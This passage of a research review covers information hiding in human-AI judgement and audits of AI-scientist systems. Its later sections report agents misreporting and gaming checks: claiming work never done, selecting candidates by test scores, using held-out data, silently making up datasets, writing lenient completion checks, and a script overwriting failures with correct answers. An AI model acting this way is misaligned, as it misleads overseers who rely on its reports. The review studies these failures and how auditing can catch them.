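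A direct test could use the tasks with divided clues, which have known answers. Every agent would first record a private vote. Some groups would then see only one another's answers, some only the clues, some only a count of the votes, and some all three. The researchers could also give the same misleading clue to one agent in some groups and to five in others. If repetition misled the trading firm, the groups with five copies should do worse even when they share only clues, and merging duplicate clues before anyone reads them should remove the difference.

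## Experiments on whether people or AI should answer first

When a person and an AI judge the same evidence, such as a scan or a submitted paper, either may copy the other's opinion after seeing it. An operator can hide the person's expectation from the AI, the AI's answer from the person, or both, until each has recorded a judgement. Forensic scientists developed detailed rules for this kind of staged disclosure before language models existed.

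### Linear sequential unmasking

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene (the trace evidence) with a suspect's prints (the reference material), so the examiner must eventually see the suspect's prints. But a smudged mark is open to interpretation, and an examiner who has just studied the suspect's prints may see their features in the smudge. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes how the FBI laboratory adopted a more linear method, partly because an official inquiry had found this kind of circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. The FBI had wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

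Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, call their procedure linear sequential unmasking. It has three steps.

1. The examiner analyses the trace evidence alone, then records the analysis and how confident they are in it.
2. The examiner sees the reference material and makes the comparison.
3. The examiner may revise the first analysis within set limits, and documents every change.

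An earlier version, from 2008, allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues object that documentation only makes a biased change easier to spot. They suggest capping the number of changes, or allowing additions but no deletions. The limit could also depend on confidence. An examiner could freely revise a feature they had marked as doubtful, but would need a blind review by a colleague to change one they had marked as certain. They would still allow some changes because the reference material can reveal a real oversight.

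The expanded 2021 version, LSU-E, covers the order in which an expert receives all information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should see only what is relevant to their task, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for applying this to real cases.

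There is good evidence that context changes conclusions. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They thought a candidate looked more like the perpetrator if they had read that the candidate had committed similar crimes, or that the software had supposedly given the candidate a high similarity score. Both kinds of information were assigned at random. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* also found that context affects such judgements.

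These experiments don't test whether unmasking information in stages makes examiners more accurate. Researchers also disagree about how large the problem is. In *Do Observer Effects Matter?*, Koppl, Charlton and colleagues (2015) criticise the methods of a 2014 study of its size, but five of the eight critics had also signed the proposal for linear sequential unmasking.

A preregistered experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested order more directly. People saw background information and a number meant to anchor them, then estimated a quantity. On the experiment's index, 0 means the estimate equals the anchor and 1 means it is as far from the anchor as the true value is. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came before the background information and 0.68 when it came after. Seeing the background information first therefore reduced anchoring, even though nobody had to commit to an estimate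 before seeing the anchor.

### When the AI knows what the person thinks

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested what happens when an AI chooses evidence after hearing someone's guess. They asked 557 people to discover a rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess. The AI, GPT-5.1, then gave another example, and the person guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people who see 2-4-6 think of a narrower rule, such as "increases by two".

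All the examples in the first three rows of the table fitted the true rule. In the last two rows, the AI had no instructions about which examples to give.

| How the AI gave feedback | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Examples chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Examples chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% |
| Instructions to validate the person's thinking | 11.8% |
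| Default behaviour | 5.9% |

People who saw random examples made the discovery five times as often as those who used the default AI, and two and a half times as often as those who used the AI instructed to be agreeable. The default AI made people 5 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although 94% of them were wrong. With random examples, confidence fell by 57 points, but the exact drop is uncertain because more people in that group left without giving a final rating.

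Even someone who reasons perfectly can fall into this trap. Suppose a person thinks there is a 70% chance that the rule is "increases by two" and a 30% chance that it is "any even numbers", and that one in ten random sets of even numbers happens to increase by two. If they guess "increases by two" and the AI replies with 8-10-12, updating by Bayes' law raises their confidence from 70% to 96%. But the AI would have given an example like that whatever the true rule was. If the rule was "any even numbers", a random example would have refuted their guess nine times out of ten. Batista and Griffiths prove that if people state guesses in proportion to their beliefs and the AI picks examples to match, the average belief across many people doesn't change, but individuals become surer of whatever they guessed.

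The fixed list did not depend on the guess, so this is close to a direct test of hiding a person's expectation from the AI. However, using a fixed list also meant that the AI did not choose the examples. A fairer comparison would use an AI that picks its own examples without access to the guess. The task was also short and abstract, with nothing at stake.

Medical diagnosis gives a more realistic test, because the person's opinion may contain real information. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight language models. Each model analysed a case alone, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses, and then with a misleading list that left out the correct one. The researchers told it to do its own analysis every time. The expert's list raised the rate at which models included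 the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, while the misleading list lowered it by 5.4 points. That drop ranged from almost none for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o.

These averages overstate how much the clinician and AI together benefit from showing the AI the clinician's list, because an AI that repeats a correct diagnosis already on the list adds no new information. Clinicians most need an independent opinion when the right diagnosis is missing from their list, and in those cases, showing the AI the list made its answers worse.

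As an alternative to hiding the list, Lopez and colleagues also tried adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. In the three models they tested, this recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses lost to the misleading list and kept the benefit of the expert's list. It was less reliable at stopping the models from repeating the most dangerous recommendations. For models that conform easily, they recommend getting the AI's analysis before entering the clinician's.

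### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up for diagnosis. One group of 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, gave the AI the case and their answers, and could then revise those answers. Graders scored the results without knowing which group each answer came from.

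Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference of 3.0 points that could easily be chance (−1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They were also slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case compared with 688, but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

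The doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's advice. The AI alone averaged 87%, so anything that made doctors less willing to follow it was likely to lower their scores. After seeing the advice, the doctors who had answered first scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, lower in 12 and the same in 83. These counts can't show how often doctors rejected good advice, because the AI may have had nothing to add in some of the unchanged cases.

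The trial also changed both who answered first and whether the AI saw the doctor's answers. When doctors went first, the AI saw their answers and, in a sample of cases, repeated all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list contained all three only 3% of the time. Doctors who answered first may therefore have gained less because they stuck to their own views, or because the AI repeated those views to them. A third group, in which the doctor and the AI both answered before either saw the other's answer, would have separated these explanations.

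### Independent answers and a tiebreaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with over 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises a person who makes the decision.

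The tiebreaker method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (3.73 to 5.27). The table shows how often each arrangement reached the right answer when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Disagreement | Person decides after AI advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% | 47% |

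People who disagreed with correct advice therefore rejected it about two-thirds of the time. They also rejected most wrong advice, but wrong advice was less common. People and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. On these figures, people with advice get about 18 of the 34 right, and the tiebreaker gets 21.

Siding with the AI in every dispute would also get 21 right. On average, the tiebreaker does no better than the AI alone, so its value depends on whether a person must approve each decision or is better than the AI at the task. It needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also does badly when people have little skill. In one study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time, the tiebreaker was less accurate than a person whose AI adviser explained its answers.

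Even without seeing the AI's answers, the second person disagreed with the wrong ones only 47% of the time, because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard.

Confidence may partly explain why people reject good advice. In an exploratory analysis of 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. For someone with a 50% chance of switching, one more point of confidence would reduce that chance to 37%. The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so the result wasn't just due to confident people being right more often.

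### Medical images and scientific reviews

Studies of medical imaging show how often people copy an AI's mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), radiologists saw mammogram ratings that were presented as an AI's, some of which were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong ratings, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

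Recent studies have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice two weeks later. The advice improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases a correct estimate became wrong after inaccurate advice. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts at the same image. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear from 63% to 23%, but very experienced readers didn't change their ratings.

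Both studies compared readers with and without AI, but neither compared the effects of who answers first. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a "clean" AI result can make radiologists search less carefully, which is a reason for them to look at the image first. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI result could help because it makes the radiologist finish the search.

People may also be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist checked a first reading by either an AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But the second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found. Final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%), mainly because the AI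 raised more false alarms.

Large experiments in scientific peer review don't settle whether people or AI should answer first. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised trial at a machine-learning conference that offered AI feedback on 20,000 reviews people had already written. Reviewers updated 27% of them, but no group saw the AI's opinion before writing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a trial at another conference that randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to stricter or looser rules on using language models, but didn't test the order of judgements. No published trial seems to have compared the two orders in data analysis.

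### Does answering first help?

Older research gives mixed support for making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding the AI's advice or requiring an answer first reduced copying more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. But three measures of this kind failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews had the most influence on people who saw them before the reviews. People who saw the summary afterwards often didn't change their opinion. The study can't show whether they were right to ignore it, because there is no correct opinion of a product.

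Delayed advice can also arrive too late to use. In a simulation of emergency care, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found that people had already answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in 103 of 306 decisions (34%) when it was correct and 31 of 102 (30%) when it was incorrect, so the delay blocked good and bad advice at similar rates.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of whether answering first helps people maintain their own skills. In it, 552 American adults practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, and others had to look at the evidence and commit to a judgement first. About eight days later, the second group was no better at checking new claims without the AI, and may have been slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, 0.62 to 1.00). The groups also received different feedback, so order may not explain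 the result. The AI was always right during practice, so the study couldn't test whether answering first protects people against its errors.

People who answer before seeing the AI's answer probably copy fewer of its errors but also ignore more of its good advice. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right in 21 disagreements for every 13 in which it was wrong. At that ratio, if answering first makes people reject an extra 10% of the correct advice in those disagreements, it must also make them reject more than an extra 16% of the wrong advice to improve accuracy. If the AI were right in nine disagreements out of ten, they would have to reject more than an extra 90% of the wrong advice. None of the recent experiments changed only the order of answering and measured both effects.

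As AI becomes more accurate than the people it advises, requiring those people to answer first becomes harder to justify as a way of improving their final decisions. It is still useful for recording what a person thought independently, provided the AI doesn't see that answer before giving its own. An operator can then check a sample of the cases where the two disagree against the correct answers to find out which is usually right.

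## Audits of what agents are shown in AI-scientist systems

Most of the experiments described so far isolate one decision, such as an analyst's choice of test. In an AI-scientist system, results can influence a series of decisions, including which idea to pursue, which program to keep and how to write up the findings. Developers' descriptions of their systems show who sees the results at each step, and audits show what ends up in the papers.

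### Who sees the results in three systems

**The Agentic Scientist** (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist, uses parallel workers to search for programs that score high on a task. Each worker runs two agents in turn. An ideation agent reads the history of earlier attempts and the conclusions other workers have shared, then writes a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist for judging whether the work carried out the idea. An execution agent then writes programs, scores them and revises them until it has used up a fixed number of evaluations.

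The plan works like a small preregistration, although the agent that writes it knows how earlier attempts turned out. The plan also doesn't determine which programs survive, because a correct program replaces the worker's current best if it scores higher, whether or not it passes the checklist. At the end, the system picks the highest-scoring program across all workers, so luck will tend to inflate that program's score. A final evaluation on separate data can correct for this. If an agent sets up the task, another agent checks that the two evaluations use different data, but researchers who set up their own task can leave out the final evaluation.

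The writing agent sees all the evidence. After the results are in, an optional step sets the paper's main thesis and the results to emphasise, which leaves room for motivated framing. As a safeguard, the writer must link its claims to their sources, and a separate audit agent checks each draft for conclusions that go beyond the data.

**Google's AI co-scientist** proposes hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a ranking agent compares hypotheses in a tournament. The system summarises patterns in the wins and losses for the other agents, which use them to improve their hypotheses. The outcome information is therefore mostly the opinion of other agents. If the ranking agent happened to favour well-known genes, the others could learn to propose them, and later rounds would seem to confirm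 that preference. The scientist receives an overview of the top-ranked hypotheses and could easily overlook a good one that lost early.

The main safeguard is that people test the surviving ideas in a laboratory. In one trial, researchers asked the system why one type of mobile DNA occurs in many species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished work. One of the system's hypotheses matched their finding. The unpublished answer served the same purpose as sealed data, but this was a single case, and the system offered several hypotheses.

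**AutoScientists** (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), from Harvard, hides the least from its agents. Its team of three analysts and six experimenters has no central planner. Every agent can see every result, including failures, and agents criticise one another's proposals before anyone runs them. If an improvement is small enough to be noise, the team repeats the run with a different random seed before accepting it. In the biomedical tasks, the labels for the final test stay outside the agents' workspace. But when a task has no separate test set, the system reports the same score that guided the search.

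One of the team's projects shows how much such a score can differ from the result on other data. The agents used a single dataset to improve a method for predicting the effects of protein mutations, and the researchers then applied the finished method to all 217 datasets in a benchmark. The correlation between the method's predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.747 to 0.840 on the development dataset, but only from 0.657 to 0.700 on average across the benchmark. Selection may explain only part of the difference, because the researchers had picked a development dataset on which the original method did badly, leaving more room for improvement.

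### Choosing candidates by their test scores

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* reports an audit of two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task invented for the audit so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

The auditors tested whether the systems compared candidates on validation data and saved the test data for a final check. They collected 20 sets of five candidate projects. In each set, the candidates ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. The auditors then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on the other data had the worst test score, and had the systems choose again. The table shows how often the systems chose each candidate in 200 trials.

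| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original test scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst validation score about half the time once that candidate had the best test score. A system that ignored the test scores would have made much the same choices as before.

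The obvious remedy is to withhold test scores from the part of the system that makes the choice. The auditors didn't test this remedy, because they reversed the scores instead of removing them. The reversal also made validation and test scores conflict much more than usual. In ordinary runs the same candidate will often lead on both, and choosing by test score then does little damage. The audit therefore shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how much this inflates published results.

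The auditors also checked whether the systems trained on the test data. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method that hadn't trained on the test data could score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no sign of such training, but The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in several runs, three times with a perfect score. In five of its 20 runs, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset, and the papers did not always disclose this. A separate program that scores every method on the official data would prevent this, but hiding the test labels can't, because an agent that makes its own test set doesn't need them.

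### Defects in finished papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited complete papers that AI agents wrote on open research problems. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to published or recent papers and listed the conditions a good study would have to meet. Nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every topic, and an AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, compared the papers with the agents' code and logs. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The table shows how many papers had each type of defect.

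| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for the baseline method are misreported | 15 |
| Fixed values are presented as computed results | 2 |

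Between 68 and 89 papers contained overstatements, either claims of work never done or misleading conclusions. The count is a range because some papers may have had both.

The table has no row for selective reporting, but the judge checked for it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalysed the judge's individual verdicts and found that papers failed 5% of the checks for selective reporting, compared with 52% of the checks that the code matched the paper. The 5% could be an underestimate, because a judge may not notice that an agent left out a result if there is no record of it. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were inadequate. These included plans time-stamped before the evaluation and lists of attempted work.

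Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers to their sources in a sample of 18 submissions. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported the baseline's score as the new method's.

Hiding results from the writer would help with such mistakes only if the writer made them because the wrong numbers looked good. Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't count how many of the wrong numbers made the agent's own method look better. Ordinary bookkeeping errors should make the method look worse about as often as better, and the remedy for them is to have a program copy numbers into the paper directly from labelled result files.

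The number of failures depends on the agent and the judge. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, whereas GPT-6-Astra had passed six, but OpenAI's agents still had the fewest defects.

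#### Lenient checks and selected results

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a completion check based on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check marked all 41 runs as complete, and the agent continued to trust it. An independent check against the plan would have exposed the gap, but hiding the results would not have.

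Epoch AI's October 2026 InnovationEval study provides a clearer case of selection by outcome. According to the summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. The agents' records show that they knew they were doing this. Without the gains from this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Sealed test data would have helped if the agents had been required to choose one run before anyone scored it.

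In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues also summarise, agents worked on questions from two unpublished papers, whose authors rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents were competent engineers but made little scientific progress, and hiding outcomes can't supply the research ability they lacked.

### Review among 936 agents

In another study from 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents posted studies with code and data to a shared server, discussed them in chat rooms and reviewed one another's work. These details come from *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), a blog post about the study's preprint.

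In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents posted a total of 32 corrections to claims they had made but not yet published. Once negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with 44% of psychologists' Registered Reports. Because the agents could see their results throughout, these findings suggest that changing what earns credit may reduce selective reporting without hiding results from agents. But there was no comparison group in which only positive results earned credit.

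The agents still often misinterpreted their results. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect.

The agents also founded a journal whose referees read only the text of the papers. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. They judged 17 of the 32 papers correctly, about the rate expected by chance.

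Reading the code worked much better. When the referees were unavailable, the agent editing the journal read the code for three papers in the queue and found within 15 minutes that no paper's code fully supported its claims. One script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from the reported 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

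A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%) and minor ones in 24 of 120 (20%), so the referees' objections were often worth checking.

### Comparisons with and without hiding

Most of these audits examine a system as it normally runs. They can show that an agent saw a test score and later reported a misleading result, but not whether it would have reported something better without the score. Three comparisons come closer to testing this.

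The audit of The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory directly tested the effect of hiding scores by having each system choose from 20 datasets in five groups of increasing difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score for each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest group. Without those scores, the figure was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from random choice. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list about 80% of the time in both conditions. Hiding the scores removed one system's bias towards easy datasets, but it didn't give either system a good way of choosing.

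In the 936-agent study, Maier reports that agents in controlled trials crowded around an early leader when they could see one another's scores. Maier gives no figures for this and doesn't say whether the crowding made the final results worse.

The AutoScientists paper tests the system with several features removed. In one version, agents could see the shared results but couldn't comment on one another's work. In another, each agent worked alone, without comments or access to the others' results. The table compares these versions with the complete system.

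| Task and measure | Complete system | Shared results, no comments | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a drug's effect on a heart channel (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Drug binding to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

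The complete system did best on every task, which Gao and colleagues take as evidence that its parts complement one another. The last two columns are a better test of sharing results, because neither version allowed comments. Sharing helped a lot with cell communication and slightly with language-model training, while agents working alone did better on the other two tasks. Agents may need criticism to make good use of shared results. The mixed results could also be due to chance, since the researchers give only one figure for each version and no margin of error.

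Even this comparison changes more than who sees the scores, because agents working alone also lose access to the best program so far and the list of failed ideas. The isolated agents in the AIRA2 experiment similarly lost useful work as well as outcome information. A cleaner test would let agents share programs and descriptions of failures while hiding the scores from some groups.

### Why auditors need the full record

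Auditors need to see outcomes, even though authors and reviewers can often work without them. To find out whether an agent chose an analysis because of its result, an auditor has to know which analyses the agent ran, what the results were, and when the agent saw them.

The auditors of The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory measured how much logs and code help in detecting flaws. For each of four kinds of flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, and asked an AI model to classify them. The model's accuracy was 51.4% with only the paper and 74.0% with the logs and code as well. For selection by test results, it detected 32% of the flawed projects from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code, while the false-alarm rate stayed about the same (25% and 27%). *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites overall accuracies of 53.7% and 81.5% from a 2026 version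 of the study.

The researchers planted some of the flaws by hand, and real ones may be harder or easier to find. Half the projects were also flawed by design, which makes the auditor look more useful than it might be in practice. With the full record, it caught 78.3% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if only one project in ten had a flaw, 22% of the projects it flagged would be flawed, so someone would still have to check each one.

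#### What the record must contain

Auditors can't detect selection from code and final results alone. The audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) reruns the submitted program and compares its score with the one in the paper, which can catch an invented score. But if an agent tried 20 useless methods and submitted the one that scored highest by chance, the program could still reproduce that score exactly. *ProbeAudit* (2026) makes a similar point about the choice of experiments. A record that contains only the winning choice can't show whether the agent had good evidence for it or was lucky.

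The record should also cover separate runs of the same study. Otherwise an operator could run an agent 50 times, publish one result and pass the audit if that run was sound on its own. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system that avoids this problem by reporting all five of its final runs.

Logs also need clear labels. In the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked by hand, a search for a number anywhere in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that lacked proper support. They wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files. Its certifications were right in 78 of 85 cases. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were correct too, so auditors shouldn't treat an uncertified number as false.

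#### Keeping the auditor separate

An auditor with full access can unblind other agents by reporting what it finds. In the tutoring example, suppose a reviewer is judging the methods without the results, and the auditor finds that the analyst opened the exam marks 20 minutes before saving its plan and ran 26 analyses. The auditor can tell the selector that the plan came too late. But if it also tells the reviewer that only one of the 26 analyses showed a gain, the review is no longer blind. The auditor should therefore report only to the selector, or wait until the reviewer's judgement is on record before sharing results with the reviewer.

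The results may also bias the auditor, as they bias human reviewers. An operator could use staged disclosure here too, showing the auditor the results only after it has checked the code and the order of events.

An audit may catch more errors if it uses a different model from the author's. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI-scientist systems, warns that the reviewing agent usually comes from the same model family as the author and so may miss the same errors. In Fujimura's system, a reviewer from another family reruns the study from its records before the author revises the paper.

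Finally, a separate program should log every run as it happens, including failed runs, and store the log where the agent under audit can't edit it. An agent's own files can make unfinished or failed work look successful, as Claude Fable 5's faulty completion check and the script that overwrote failed attempts both show.
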